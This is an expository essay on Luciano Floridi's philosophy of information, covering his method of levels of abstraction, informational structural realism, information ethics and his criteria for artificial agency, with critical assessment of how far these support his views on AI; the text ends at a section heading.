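# Luciano Floridi's philosophy of information as the foundation of his AI views

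## The program and its method of levels of abstraction

Luciano Floridi, born in Rome in 1964, is an Italian and British philosopher who directs the Digital Ethics Center at Yale and is also a professor at Bologna, after a career spent mostly at Oxford. Outside philosophy, he is known mainly for his views on artificial intelligence. He argues that AI is a new kind of agency that needs no intelligence, that people remain responsible for what it does, and that governing it is a task of design. A much more general program, the philosophy of information, underlies these views. Floridi began it in the late 1990s, and it treats information as a basic concept through which philosophers can analyse knowledge, being, agency and value. One could accept the program and reject the views on AI, or the reverse, which raises the question of how much the program supports those views.

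Floridi planned the program as four volumes, together titled *Principia Philosophiae Informationis*. *The Philosophy of Information* (2011) deals with what information and knowledge are, *The Ethics of Information* (2013) with right and wrong in an informational environment, and *The Logic of Information* (2019) with how people make knowledge, which Floridi regards as a kind of design. The last volume is to be about politics. Floridi announced it in 2013 as volume three, *The Policies of Information*, but *Information and design* (Gorichanaz, Furner and colleagues, 2020), a symposium on the 2019 book, lists it as still to come, with the title *The Politics of Information*. In *The Tetralogy Project*, on his website, Floridi argues that information deserves its own philosophy because it is as fundamental as truth, knowledge or good and evil. He thinks philosophers can express those concepts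 in terms of information because it is a thinner concept.

The preface to the second volume sums up the first. Semantic information is well-formed, meaningful and truthful data. A wrong departure time in a railway timetable is therefore meaningful data but not semantic information. Knowledge is relevant semantic information for which the knower can properly account. Humans are the only known "semantic engines", things that understand meaning and use it to make new meaningful things. The word "known" leaves open the possibility that others will be discovered.

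In the third volume, Floridi compares making information to cooking. A dish depends heavily on its ingredients but does not depict them. On this view, models of the world are human products, but people do not make them from nothing.

### From typed variable to gradient

Floridi worked out the method of levels of abstraction with J. W. Sanders, a computer scientist at Oxford. They took it from Formal Methods, the branch of computer science that uses discrete mathematics to specify what a system must do. In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) report that they had to develop it because they could not otherwise define what an agent is. Floridi later restated it on his own in *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, with Kant's antinomies as the test case.

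A typed variable is a name together with a set, its type, which contains every value the variable may take. An observable is a typed variable together with an interpretation, which states what feature of the system the variable stands for. Suppose a researcher in Oxford and another in Rome each use a variable *h*, ranging over the rational numbers, for a person's height, one in feet and the other in metres. They have the same typed variable but two different observables, because the values differ for any given person. An observable may exist only for the purposes of an analysis and, despite the name, need not be something anyone can perceive or measure.

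A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Floridi and Sanders illustrate it with three levels that describe the same wine. A taster's observables are bouquet, acidity and tannin; a buyer's are maker, vintage and price; and a cellar-keeper's are serving temperature and the number of bottles left.

The types of the observables usually allow combinations of values that the system cannot show. For example, four traffic lights at a crossroads, each red, amber or green, give 81 combinations, including green in all directions. The method therefore adds a behaviour, a condition on the observables that excludes such combinations. A level of abstraction together with its behaviour is called a "moderated" level.

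A gradient of abstractions, finally, is a finite set of moderated levels with a relation between each pair, which specifies which values at one level go with which values at the other. Write *p*₀ and *p*₁ for the behaviours at two levels and *R* for the relation between them. The levels must then satisfy a condition:

*p*₁(*c*) ⇒ there is some *a* such that *R*(*a*, *c*) and *p*₀(*a*)

Whatever the second level permits must correspond to something the first permits. Without this condition, the levels would be unconnected descriptions. Two kinds of gradient are especially useful. In a nested gradient, each level refines the one before it, so every finer value comes from exactly one coarser value and every coarser value has at least one finer counterpart. In a disjoint gradient, the levels share no observables and cover different aspects of the system.

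Take a traffic light in Rome. The first level, L₀, has a single observable, *colour*, of type {red, amber, green}. That choice leaves out the brightness of the lamp, the height of the post and how long the light has been red, none of which a driver needs in order to stop. Someone who has to build the light needs to know what counts as red. So the second level, L₁, has an observable *wl*, which stands for wavelength and ranges over the positive real numbers. Most positive numbers are not the wavelength of any traffic light, and L₁ therefore needs a behaviour. If λ and λ′ mark the lower and upper limits of each colour, it is:

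(λ_red ≤ *wl* ≤ λ′_red) or (λ_amber ≤ *wl* ≤ λ′_amber) or (λ_green ≤ *wl* ≤ λ′_green)

The relation pairs each colour with the wavelengths in its band. If red runs from, say, 620 to 750 nanometres, the relation pairs a reading of 700 with red. A reading of 470, which is blue, falls in no band, so the behaviour excludes it. The condition on gradients holds because every wavelength that L₁ permits lies in some band and so has a colour at L₀. If the bands do not overlap, the two levels are also nested, because each permitted wavelength then has only one colour and every colour has its wavelengths.

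In Oxford, traffic lights show red and amber together for part of the cycle, so Floridi and Sanders add a fourth value, red-amber, to the type of *colour*. They do not consider how this change affects L₁. Red-amber has no single wavelength, so it has no counterpart at L₁ and the nesting fails. A numerically precise level can therefore miss a distinction that drivers make. The builder needs a wavelength for each lamp, or some richer type.

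Chess supplies a more drastic case. Imagine spectators who see the board only along its files, the columns that run from one player to the other. They can tell which pieces stand on each file but not how far up the board. A knight hops one or two files sideways. A bishop looks just like a rook that is moving along a rank, and a rook that moves along its file seems not to move at all. Whether a move ends in a capture looks like chance. "Files-chess", as Floridi and Sanders call it, seems almost random, though the players are following strict rules throughout, and the disorder comes entirely from the choice of observables. Add a second view, along the ranks, and the two together give back the ordinary game. (Strictly, each piece must then carry its own label. If the spectators know only that a piece is a pawn, an opening advance of one square looks the same in both views whichever of the eight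 pawns makes it.)

### What the method offers

Floridi and Sanders claim three advantages for stating the level before the argument starts. One is that it settles which questions have answers. At the driver's level, the question of whether the red has drifted towards orange has no answer, because no value of *colour* would record the change. A finer level gives a model with more information, so stating the level also limits what the model can contain.

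Stating levels explicitly also guards against arguments that shift between levels unnoticed, including what the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle called category mistakes. In the Turing test, for example, a judge questions a machine and a person by text and tries to tell them apart. Opponents complain that the test leaves out creativity, embodiment, or emotion. In Floridi's terms, they want more observables, and we can ask them which ones, with which values.

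The remaining advantage concerns ontological commitment, or what a theory takes to exist. A theorist who chooses a level accepts that certain types of thing exist, and one who accepts the resulting model also accepts particular instances of them. Floridi compares this to buying a car. Deciding on a Volkswagen Polo commits a buyer to the existence of that type of car, while buying the blue one in the car park commits them to that particular car. When Floridi later asks readers to adopt an informational level for reality as a whole, they are entitled to use the same distinction to ask which types of thing they would be accepting.

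All three are benefits of disclosure. A stated level shows what someone has assumed, and the assumption may still be a bad one.

The formal part also has gaps. Every observable needs an interpretation, and Floridi and Sanders concede that the interpretation stays informal. One possible repair, taken from computer science, is to add annotations, which are notes outside the formal description that specify which perspective the reader should take on it. Annotated levels could express meaning that sets of observables alone leave out, and would make it easier to see how one level relates to the next. Abstract machines, the idealised computers of theory, are also a problem because an analysis of them can involve an unbounded number of levels, while the 2004 definition of a gradient allows only finitely many. Neither problem defeats the method, but both suggest that the definitions need more work.

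Floridi and Sanders acknowledge a larger limit. The method works where a theory with well-defined types would work, and they do not know whether minds or societies fit such a theory. That leaves an important question open for a program that goes on to make claims about intelligence and social responsibility.

### Relativism

If every description depends on a level, and people choose the levels, it can seem that people choose what is true. Floridi and Sanders strengthen this worry in their reply to Donald Davidson, the American philosopher who argued in 1974 against the idea of conceptual schemes that cannot be translated into one another. They reply that his argument concerns languages and their speakers, whereas even a thermometer operates at a level, and that levels can be untranslatable, as with the taster's and the buyer's levels for wine. They therefore need to explain why their view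 doesn't mean that anything goes.

On their account, one level of abstraction may be better than another because it fits better with other levels, makes fuller use of the same data, or explains and predicts more. Floridi later calls this position "relationism". For example, Alice is tall beside Bob but not in a basketball team, though her height is the same. If Bob asks for her telephone number, she may include the country code or leave it out, but a string of letters would not be an acceptable answer. The purpose of the request usually determines which level is better.

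Bynum (2013), in *On the Possibility of Quantum Informational Structural Realism*, defends Floridi on the ground that ultimate reality may be unknowable but still imposes constraints and offers affordances (possibilities of use), which some models accommodate better than others. Floridi counts astrology and homeopathy among the ill-conceived constructions. In its review of *The Logic of Information*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks whether giving up the idea that knowledge represents the world is a revolution, given that Richard Rorty had attacked that idea before Floridi. If Floridi adds something to Rorty, it is probably his insistence that reality constrains our models.

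The reply succeeds against the charge that "anything goes". Files-chess is a bad level for someone who wants to follow a game of chess, whatever their taste. But the ranking of levels depends on the purpose. Whether the cellar-keeper's level is better than the taster's has no answer until someone explains what the level is for. When two parties want different things from a description, the method can show them that they disagree about purposes, but it can do little more.

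Choosing a level of abstraction to suit one's purpose does no harm with wine. It matters more when the level decides a disputed status, as in Floridi and Sanders's example of a learning program that counts as an agent for a user who cannot see the code but not for one who can. A vendor and a court might each have a reasonable purpose and reach opposite answers. The 2004 paper provides no way to argue about the purposes themselves.

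A reply in *The Ethics of Information* has the same limit. Critics had objected that nothing can have intrinsic value if its value depends on the observer's level of abstraction. Floridi answers that describing water by its chemical composition does not make it merely subjective that water is H₂O. That is true, but the chemical level is justified by what it explains and predicts. The comparison supports an informational level only if that level is justified too.

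### Computation and the abstraction fallacy

Hector Zenil's objection comes from the theory of computation. Floridi had presented Turing's imitation game as a lesson in method, since it replaces a vague question about thinking with a precise one at a suitable level. Zenil (2014), in *Levels of Abstraction and the Apparent Contradictory Philosophical Legacy*, draws the opposite lesson from Turing's other great contribution, universal computation. Turing proved that a single machine can read the description of any other and behave as that machine would on any input. One machine can therefore run every program, and even the distinction between programs and data disappears because either can be encoded as the other. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, similarly showed that pictures, sounds and text can all be reduced to strings of yes-or-no answers. Nobody could recognise a word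 processor from a page of its machine code, yet it is the same software that appears on the screen. Zenil concludes that universality is the fundamental fact and that levels are a practical necessity for finite creatures.

Floridi and Sanders can accept nearly all of this. They had already given up ontological levelism, the view that nature comes in layers, and they write that "Nature does not know about LoAs [levels of abstraction] either". Zenil's objection is stronger against their claim that some levels cannot be translated into each other, since a translation exists between any two levels of one program, even if the result is unreadable. But universality concerns what machines compute, and it gives no reason to think that a wine's acidity can be translated into its price.

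The most recent challenge concerns what can be concluded from a level of abstraction. In 2026 Alexander Lerchner used the term "abstraction fallacy" for the mistake of treating an abstract computational description as an intrinsic physical process. His target is the theory that running the right program is enough for consciousness. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, count Floridi among his forerunners. Floridi and Lerchner both hold that computational descriptions depend on an observer and that one physical system admits several of them. According to Bishop and Nasuto, they differ in scope, because Floridi offers a modelling method that is broadly neutral about what exists, whereas Lerchner makes the ontological claim that consciousness requires particular physical dynamics. They treat Lerchner's argument as a constraint on Floridi's method, under which levels remain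 useful but a computational level does not justify inferring that the system is intrinsically computational, still less that it has experiences.

The method may not be entirely neutral, since Floridi and Sanders present it as a way to make ontological commitments explicit. They should be able to accept that a level of description cannot establish that a machine has a mind, because they deny that models uncover the intrinsic nature of anything. If so, a level of description also cannot establish by itself that the machine lacks a mind, a consequence that Bishop and Nasuto do not draw. An analyst who describes a language model through its inputs, outputs and training data will find no understanding, because none of those observables stands for understanding. Floridi's claim that humans are the only known semantic engines therefore needs support from outside the method, either from a theory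 of meaning or from evidence about what machines can do.

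## The infosphere, informational reality and the moral worth of things

The method of levels of abstraction concerns how people describe things. Floridi also has a theory of what exists, called informational structural realism, and an ethics in which everything that exists deserves some respect. The theory is the background to his explanation of why machines succeed where they do. The ethics gives AI systems a very modest moral standing.

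### Informational structural realism

The theory begins with a puzzle about science. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the success of scientific predictions would be a miracle unless some form of realism were true. Larry Laudan pointed out that scientists have discarded many theories that once predicted well, and will probably discard the present ones too. Structural realists try to accommodate both points by holding that a successful theory may be wrong about what things are but right about the relations between them. For instance, physicists kept Fresnel's equations for light after they abandoned his idea that light travels through an ether.

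Floridi, in *A Defence of Informational Structural Realism* (2008), describes a structure by four sets: objects, their properties, the relations among them, and the operations that take the system from one state to another. Structural realists disagree about what the objects are. Epistemic structural realists think we can know only the relations, while the intrinsic nature of the objects stays hidden. Ontic structural realists think there is no such hidden nature, and the radical ones deny that objects exist at all. Floridi rejects the radical view, partly because it could lead to a regress of structures made of structures. He defends a moderate version, in which objects exist but are themselves structural.

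His argument has three steps. He first tries to show that the epistemic and ontic views are compatible. A theory's level of abstraction determines what we accept as existing when we adopt the theory. It is safest to commit only to relations, so the epistemic view is right about what a theory should claim about the system it describes. The ontic view concerns a further question, what the objects must be like for anyone to know their relations, and on that view they are structural.

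One objection is that relations need things to relate, so the things must come first. In the second step of his argument in *Informational realism*, Floridi replies that difference is at least as fundamental as the things that differ, because it helps make them what they are. A dot on a page, for example, is a dot only because it differs from the paper around it.

In the third step, Floridi uses object-oriented programming to explain what a structural object could be. Programmers bundle data with the operations that act on them and call the bundle an object. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, Floridi gives the example of a chess pawn. The pawn consists of data, such as its colour and position, and a few rules about how it moves, captures and is promoted. The piece of wood is only a placeholder, and players who lose it can use a cork instead. Floridi concludes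 that the world is the totality of informational objects dynamically interacting with each other.

Floridi supposes that differences in reality itself lie behind the data people record. He calls these differences "dedomena", and Bynum quotes his description of them as "data in the wild". Floridi says that nobody can give an example, since dedomena are data before anyone has interpreted them.

The first two steps show, at most, that a world of structural objects is a coherent idea. The third offers a clear model of such objects, but the model could still be false. According to Bynum, Floridi justifies the informational interpretation by "epistemic reasons", and the theory's advantages include portability, scalability and interoperability. Those would be good reasons to describe the world informationally even if the world were something else. The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general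 difficulty in 1928. He objected that knowledge of structure alone is almost empty, because one can arrange any sufficiently large collection of things to fit any given structure. Floridi leaves this objection for later. He thinks it is less damaging than critics believe, but accepts that it remains a concern for his own view.

Informational structural realism does not imply that the universe is a computer. In *Against digital ontology* (2009), Floridi argued that "digital" and "analogue" are features of how an observer presents reality at some level, and that reality itself is neither. Berto and Tagliabue (2014), in *The world is either digital or analogue*, raise three difficulties for this argument, including that intuition does not support it. It is hard to see how differences in the world could be neither discrete nor continuous if they exist before anyone describes them. Floridi's views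 on AI do not seem to depend on who is right.

### The infosphere and re-ontologizing

Floridi modelled the word "infosphere" on "biosphere", and in *The Ethics of Information* he gives it two senses. In the narrow sense, it is the whole environment of informational entities, with their properties, processes and relations. This includes offline and analogue information as well as the internet. In the wide sense, the infosphere is reality described in informational terms. Which sense applies depends on whether information has to mean something, as a Wikipedia article does, or can also be a physical pattern, like the magnetic states of the disk that stores the article.

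The two senses are easy to confuse. When Floridi writes that humanity is migrating into the infosphere, he must mean the narrow one, because everything has always been in the wide one. When he writes that people ought to care for the infosphere, he means the wide one. He expects people to interpret more of the world informationally until the two senses coincide. But a stone that nobody has recorded already belongs to the wide infosphere and may never enter the narrow one. The spread of digital technology is therefore not evidence that reality is informational.

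"Re-ontologizing" is Floridi's term for a redesign so radical that it changes what a thing is, as well as what we can do with it. A vinyl record, for example, wears out, and its owner cannot both give it away and keep it. Copies of a music file are all equally good and cost almost nothing, and the right to use the file matters at least as much as owning it. Computers have changed in a similar way. A "virtual machine" is a computer that exists as software on another computer, and a provider can create or close one in minutes. Floridi traces these changes to a single fact, that digital data and the programs that process them are now the same kind of thing, so information flows between them with little of what he calls "ontological friction".

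Floridi's structural realism makes it awkward to claim that the nature of these things has really changed, because on that view we do not know the intrinsic nature of anything. He addresses a related worry in Syndicate's online symposium on his book *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Replying to the ethicist Alessandro Blasimme, he says that people act directly on things in themselves even though they cannot know them. Someone who eats an apple eats the apple itself and not an appearance of it. That is a fair point, but it shows only that we alter things, which requires no knowledge of their essence. Floridi's account of AI needs only a more modest and safer reading of "re-ontologizing", on which digital technology changes which properties a thing has and what can interact with it.

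### Enveloping

If programs deal most easily with digital things, engineers can make a machine more successful by making its surroundings more digital, or more orderly in some other way that suits it. Floridi calls this enveloping, a term from robotics, where an envelope is the space that engineers arrange around a robot so that it can work. His usual example is the dishwasher. Engineers built a closed box in which jets of hot, soapy water are enough to clean dishes, instead of an android that scrubs them at a sink. People learned to stack their plates to suit the box, which cleans them without the skill of a person washing by hand.

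*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* generalises the example by distinguishing difficult tasks, which require skill, from complex tasks, which require computation. Tying a shoelace is difficult in this sense but needs hardly any computation. Since computers have plenty of computing power and little skill, Floridi advises designers to translate difficult tasks into complex ones by changing the environment. This may be worthwhile even if the task becomes enormously more complex, provided that it also becomes less difficult.

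He also compares chess with football. The rules of chess are constitutive, meaning that no chess moves exist without them and they generate every legal move. The rules of football only constrain how people may kick a ball, which people could do before any rules existed. If designers can turn a task into a game with constitutive rules, an AI system can play against itself and produce its own training data. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess this way from the rules alone. Floridi thinks AI will become the best "player" on the planet only under these conditions.

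This implies that AI will do best where rules settle every move, or where people have rebuilt the environment to suit it, and will struggle elsewhere. The general-purpose systems of 2026 confirm part of this prediction. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics, where a proof checker, a program that accepts only valid logical steps, defines the legal moves as strictly as the rules of chess do. They are also very good at programming, where a programmer can immediately test whether code runs.

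But the same systems can also translate a poem, discuss a medical worry or draft a difficult letter. These tasks have no constitutive rules. Grammar limits what one can write in a letter, much as the offside rule limits a footballer, but it does not generate good letters. The systems learned largely from text that people had written for each other, not for machines. If the prediction is that AI must struggle wherever rules only constrain a task, then it was wrong.

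Floridi could reply that humanity unintentionally enveloped the world for language models by putting so much of its writing online. This is partly true, since the models could not exist without that text. But if any data a system learns from counts as an envelope, no success could count against the theory. The theory is more plausible as a claim about degree, that AI is most reliable where someone can check each result mechanically. A robot that could wash dishes in any stranger's kitchen would be a good test of the stronger claim, because nobody would have adapted the kitchen for it.

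Enveloping does not depend on informational structural realism. A dishwasher would work just as well if reality ultimately consisted of atoms or of ideas in the mind of God. But the concept does carry a practical warning, because people are part of the environment that designers adapt. Blasimme points to Floridi's own question of whether people are the purpose of this process or only a means to it. In the same symposium, replying to the legal philosopher Massimo Durante, Floridi adds that citizens may come to live under constitutive rules that they do not perceive and have never accepted.

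### Information ethics

Environmental ethics holds that living things deserve respect for their own sake and that suffering is bad in itself. In *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope*, Floridi forms his own theory by replacing life with existence and suffering with entropy. Everything that exists then has some claim to respect, including paintings, stars, stones, past civilisations and people not yet born. Floridi starts from the moral patient, meaning whatever an action affects, and considers what is good for it.

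His main argument, in the paper that contains the chess pawn, concerns Mary, an ordinary human being whose moral worth nobody doubts. Kant attributed this worth to her rationality. Floridi imagines her without one property after another until she is a brainless body, and suggests that we would still owe her some respect, which Kant's theory cannot explain. Her worth might instead depend on being alive, but Floridi sees no good reason why life should matter and existence should not. He therefore extends moral worth down to the lowest level, where all that remains is being an informational object. He also argues that moral concern has historically spread from the citizen to the whole biosphere, and that including all informational objects would be one more step.

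Another possible explanation for our reaction to Mary is that we respect her body because of the person she was, or for the sake of those who love her. Neither reason applies to a grain of sand. The past spread of moral concern is also a weak guide to whether it should extend to sand, since each earlier extension had its own reason, such as the discovery that animals feel pain, and sand would need a comparable one.

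The basic evil in this theory is entropy, in a metaphysical sense. It means the destruction of an informational entity, or the loss of some of its properties, so that a poorer thing takes its place. In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi calls his choice of word "very unfortunate", because readers kept confusing it with the entropy of physics. He then states four principles, which he compares to those of medical ethics:

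0. Do not cause entropy in the infosphere.
1. Prevent entropy in the infosphere.
2. Remove entropy from the infosphere.
3. Promote the flourishing of informational entities, and of the whole infosphere, by preserving, cultivating and enriching them.

Complying with the later principles has more moral value, while violating the earlier ones deserves more blame, so causing entropy is worse than failing to promote flourishing. An action deserves approval if it satisfies the null principle, number 0, and at least one other. Few actions fully meet this standard. Floridi accepts that most conduct we call good causes some entropy but leaves the infosphere better off on balance.

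The worth that all things share is minimal, and other considerations can override it. A dangerous virus has some worth, but people should still destroy it for the sake of everything it would harm. A spider's life also counts for less than a human's. An entity ranks higher the more it contributes to the well-being of the infosphere, and Floridi says that judging this takes practical wisdom and "not a pocket calculator".

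Floridi's claim in one chapter that an increase in entropy is never morally justified, even when it is inevitable, is hard to reconcile with his claim in another that destroying something may be mandatory. The two are compatible if what counts is the net effect on the whole infosphere, because killing a virus then causes no overall increase in entropy. But this brings the theory close to consequentialism, which judges actions by their results. Floridi had claimed an advantage over consequentialism on this point, since he holds that torturing a child remains evil whatever good comes of it, and a theory of net effects cannot guarantee that.

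### AI systems as moral patients

A language model is an informational entity, so it has minimal worth, and deleting it for no reason would be a small wrong. The same is true of a spreadsheet or a pebble. Floridi warns readers not to mistake information ethics for a defence of robots like C-3PO from *Star Wars*. He wants people to describe everything on the list of things that matter, themselves included, in informational terms, and isn't proposing to add machines to that list.

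Some entities have a much higher standing. *The Ethics of Information* reserves the greatest dignity for responsible agents, and Floridi includes among them "human beings, full-AI agents, extraterrestrial minds, angels, gods, and God". When he first set out the theory, in 1999, he wrote "full-AI robots" instead of "full-AI agents". They deserve the most respect because only they can both know the infosphere and take care of it, by consciously carrying out projects of their own. Floridi can consistently deny this dignity to existing AI because he believes it has agency without intelligence, and he would say that nobody has yet built a full-AI agent.

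Such a machine would need knowledge, consciousness and self-determination, but information ethics contains no test for any of them. The method of abstraction does not provide one either, since describing a machine at a given level cannot show whether it has a mind.

Most people who worry about the welfare of AI systems want to know whether the systems can suffer. In information ethics, however, someone can wrong a machine that feels nothing, if only slightly, and suffering matters as one of several ways an entity can be diminished. The theory therefore gives machines without feelings more moral weight than its rivals do, but it is less clear that it would give enough weight to a machine's pain.

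Floridi compares the world to property in a trust. Past and present generations have donated it, living agents look after it as trustees, and all present and future entities, including AI systems, are beneficiaries. The trustees are human, and Floridi says we cannot presume to share stewardship unless someone discovers another form of intelligence in the universe.

More recently, Floridi has been cautious about moral status. In his reply to Blasimme in Syndicate, from 2024 or later, he says that thinking of AI as agency raises important questions about moral status and responsibility that "still need much more research". Information ethics is unlikely to contribute much to that research, because its distinctive claim concerns only the worth that AI systems share with pebbles, while the disputed question is whether they have any worth beyond that.

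### Objections and replies

In chapter 16 of *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi answers nineteen objections from an imaginary sceptic. One, associated with the information systems researcher Mikko Siponen, is that the theory is too abstract to apply. Floridi replies that a textbook of Newtonian physics is not enough to repair a car, and that the declaration of human rights does not specify how a manager should handle a case of cyberstalking. In his view, foundations guide the methods that solve such problems. He also lists works that apply his theory to the digital divide, computer games, online trust and other topics, including several he wrote or co-wrote.

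The comparison with physics is not very apt. Two engineers who use Newton's laws to calculate whether a bridge will stand will get the same answer. Information ethics has no measure of entropy, and two people who accept all four principles may disagree about whether to preserve an old building or replace it with a better one. Under the principles, destroying the building is a loss, but people must judge for themselves how large a loss it is. Siponen's objection therefore still largely holds.

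The philosophers Kenneth Himma and Philip Brey attack the theory's foundation because they see no reason why being an informational object should give a thing any worth. Brey suggests that many inanimate things do deserve respect, but because of what they mean or could mean to persons. Floridi responds by shifting the burden of proof. He says we should ask what in the universe is worthless in itself, and treat each thing as valuable until someone proves it "guilty". He also argues that people need good reasons to start hating something but none to start loving it, so there is no harm in respecting too much.

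This is attractive as a rule of caution, but it does not prove that everything has worth. Floridi presents his argument as elementary logic, in which a claim is true if its denial is false. But he has shown only that he knows of no good reason for the denial, which does not make the denial false. Respecting everything also takes resources. Keeping every retired AI model in working order would take electricity and equipment that people could use for something else, and anyone who has to choose needs to know whether the models have worth.

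Floridi has a better reply to the complaint that his theory puts a human being on a level with a vat of toxic waste. All things can have moral worth without having equal worth, just as all physical things have size without being the same size. This refutes the charge that the theory treats them as equals, but it doesn't explain why the vat should have any worth at all.

His most revealing reply is to the charge that he derives values from facts. He says this would be a fallacy if reality contained no value to begin with, but he follows Plato and Spinoza in holding that being and goodness belong together. He concedes that it may take "a spiritualistic form of naturalism" to find this attractive. His case for the worth of things therefore rests on a very old premise about goodness, and a follower of Spinoza could affirm that worth without ever having heard of information. Accepting every step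 of informational structural realism would still leave a follower of Hume free to deny that pebbles or language models have any worth.

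## What counts as an agent, and why Floridi says AI acts without intelligence

According to information ethics, people can wrong AI systems, if only slightly. Floridi also holds that these systems can do good and evil themselves, without having minds. Floridi and Sanders (2004) argued for this in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, nearly two decades before ChatGPT. Floridi's later thesis that AI is agency without intelligence grew out of that paper, although "agency" seems to have changed meaning since then.

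### Three criteria

In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi begins with Alice, an ordinary person, and asks what makes her an agent, leaving morality aside for the moment. One answer is that she belongs to an environment and produces effects in it. But an earthquake does that too. He therefore describes her at a finer level of abstraction, which adds three criteria:

- Interactivity: the agent and its environment can act on each other.
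- Autonomy: the agent can change its state without a stimulus from outside.
- Adaptability: the agent's interactions can change the rules by which it changes its state.

An artificial agent is an artefact that meets all three. None of them mentions a belief or a choice, and "autonomy" demands much less than it does in ordinary speech. Floridi illustrates the criteria with things that someone might watch through a video camera for thirty seconds:

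| Example | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | no | no | no |
| Pendulum | no | yes | no |
| Solar system | no | yes | yes |
| Postbox | yes | no | no |
| Thermostat | yes | no | yes |
| Juggernaut | yes | yes | no |
| Alice | yes | yes | yes |

He gives no example of a thing that is only adaptable, because he finds it difficult to imagine one. (It is also difficult to see how thirty seconds of film could show that the solar system adapts.)

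Changing the level of abstraction can change which criteria an object meets. Floridi and Sanders note that a rock seen from ten metres away for ten seconds does not interact with anything. Over a longer period it erodes, and it absorbs sunlight by day and releases the energy at night. A pendulum is merely autonomous if the observables leave out gravity and air resistance. Once they include air resistance it becomes adaptable, and once they include the whistling sound it makes it becomes interactive. Unless these additions mean the pendulum is no longer autonomous, which Floridi and Sanders do not suggest, it now meets all three criteria, though few people would call it an agent.

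A machine made of matchboxes makes their example of learning software easier to follow. In 1961 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, described Menace, which learns to play noughts and crosses. In Floridi's account, Menace has 304 boxes, one for each position in which it may have to move. Each box contains beads whose colours stand for the legal moves, and the operator draws one at random and plays that move. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads it played. After a draw, the operator adds another bead of the same colour to each box used, and after a win, three more. Losing moves gradually disappear until Menace cannot lose.

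Someone who watches a single game sees an interactive, autonomous player but cannot see it adapt. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its play improve, so at that level Menace is an agent. But someone who can read the operator's instructions and look into the boxes sees only a fixed procedure for adding and removing beads. Those rules never change, so at this level Menace is not an agent. Floridi thinks the way Menace adapts is representative of machine learning in general. He accepts that whoever chooses a level must justify the choice.

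### Mindless morality

In Floridi's account, an agent is a moral agent if it is capable of "morally qualifiable" actions, meaning actions that can cause good or evil. He describes two agents in a hospital, H and W. Both record data about patients, make flexible decisions, and revise their procedures after treatments succeed or fail. Suppose H kills a patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other is a program, but an observer limited to these observables cannot tell which is which. Floridi concludes that anyone who counts the human as a moral agent must count the program as one too.

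Two things may look the same at some level only because that level leaves out the difference between them. Floridi therefore considers the objection that programs have no goals. He answers that we can easily add goal-directed behaviour to the level, and that both H and W will then show it. He prefers to leave goals out so that the analysis can also cover groups and organisations.

A critic might say that a moral agent must intend its actions. Floridi replies that nobody has guaranteed access to another agent's mental states, so the analysis should rely on what we can observe. He adds that for a consequentialist, people would still be moral agents if they were zombies with no feelings or intentions, since they would still increase or reduce well-being. This example will persuade only those who already think that having good or bad effects is enough to make something a moral agent. *Moral zombies*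 (Véliz, 2021) uses zombies, imaginary beings physically identical to conscious people but without any experience, to argue that algorithms are not moral agents.

His reply about freedom is weaker. He says artificial agents are free in the sense that they are not deterministic, and that "they could have acted differently had they chosen differently". Menace could have played another move, because the operator draws its beads at random. But a roulette wheel would also be free in this sense, since it could have stopped at another number. And by saying "chosen", he assumes the ability that the critic doubts.

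Floridi thinks the only strong objection is that nobody can hold a program responsible. He agrees that blaming one would be ridiculous, but he distinguishes being the source of an evil from being to blame for it. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person is a source of good, though for the dog the search is a game. "Mindless morality" is the claim that something can be a source of good or evil without free will, mental states or responsibility. The dog example supports the part about responsibility, but it is weaker support for the part about mental states, since a dog that plays a game presumably has some.

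To evaluate a moral agent, Floridi uses a threshold function, *f*, which takes the values of all the observables at a level and returns a single value. People agree on a tolerance, *t*, and the agent is morally good if, at all times:

*f*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₙ) ≤ *t*

For a thermostat that monitors hospital patients, *f* could be the distance between their actual and desired well-being. For a spam filter, it could be the percentage of messages the filter sorts wrongly. Using a percentage matters because, according to *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, one action that violates the threshold makes an agent evil. If the threshold applied to each message separately, almost every spam filter would be evil.

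Floridi accepts that people set the tolerance by ethical judgement. The procedure is then much like quality control, and a factory could grade kettles by the same method. It is a reasonable way to decide whether a machine is safe to use, but people do all the moral thinking before the machine is switched on, when they decide what to measure and how much failure to tolerate.

### What the designer sees

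Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, accept Floridi and Sanders's method of abstraction but not their conclusion. They consider artificial agents controlled by a table. The user sees only what the agent does, while the designer can also see the table. If the agent cannot modify its table, the designer can tell it apart from a human. They conclude that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. They argue that the designer still has strong moral responsibility for an agent that can rewrite its whole table and has some form of learning and intentionality, even if that agent meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions.

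In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi answers an objection of this kind without naming a critic. He doubts that an agent stops being a moral agent just because there is a level at which we can attribute its behaviour to its designer. If it did, we might one day have to conclude from neuroscience that human beings aren't moral agents either. This is a good reply to the suggestion that nothing with a visible mechanism can be a moral agent, but it doesn't affect the claim about responsibility. No engineer wrote the table for a human brain, and Floridi says that engineers remain responsible for what they design.

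Neither side was writing about language models, but the dispute easily applies to them. A chatbot may have fixed weights, meaning the billions of numbers set during training no longer change. But if a user asks for shorter answers, the answers stay short for the rest of the conversation, so at the user's level the chatbot seems to adapt. Its autonomy is less clear. An ordinary chatbot waits for a message, but one set to work on a long task may continue for hours without another message. At the user's level, a chatbot working this way could well be an agent.

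An engineer can see the weights and the whole text of the conversation. The chatbot performs the same calculation on that text for every new word, and the request for shorter answers is part of the text. The weights are a table that the chatbot cannot modify, and the text so far has the same role as the beads in the matchboxes. At the engineer's level the chatbot does not adapt, so by Floridi's criteria it is not an agent. Grodzinsky and colleagues would presumably add that its designers bear full responsibility for what it does. Floridi can therefore claim that AI is a form of agency at the levels where people use it, but not at every level.

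### From the 2004 paper to the 2025 book

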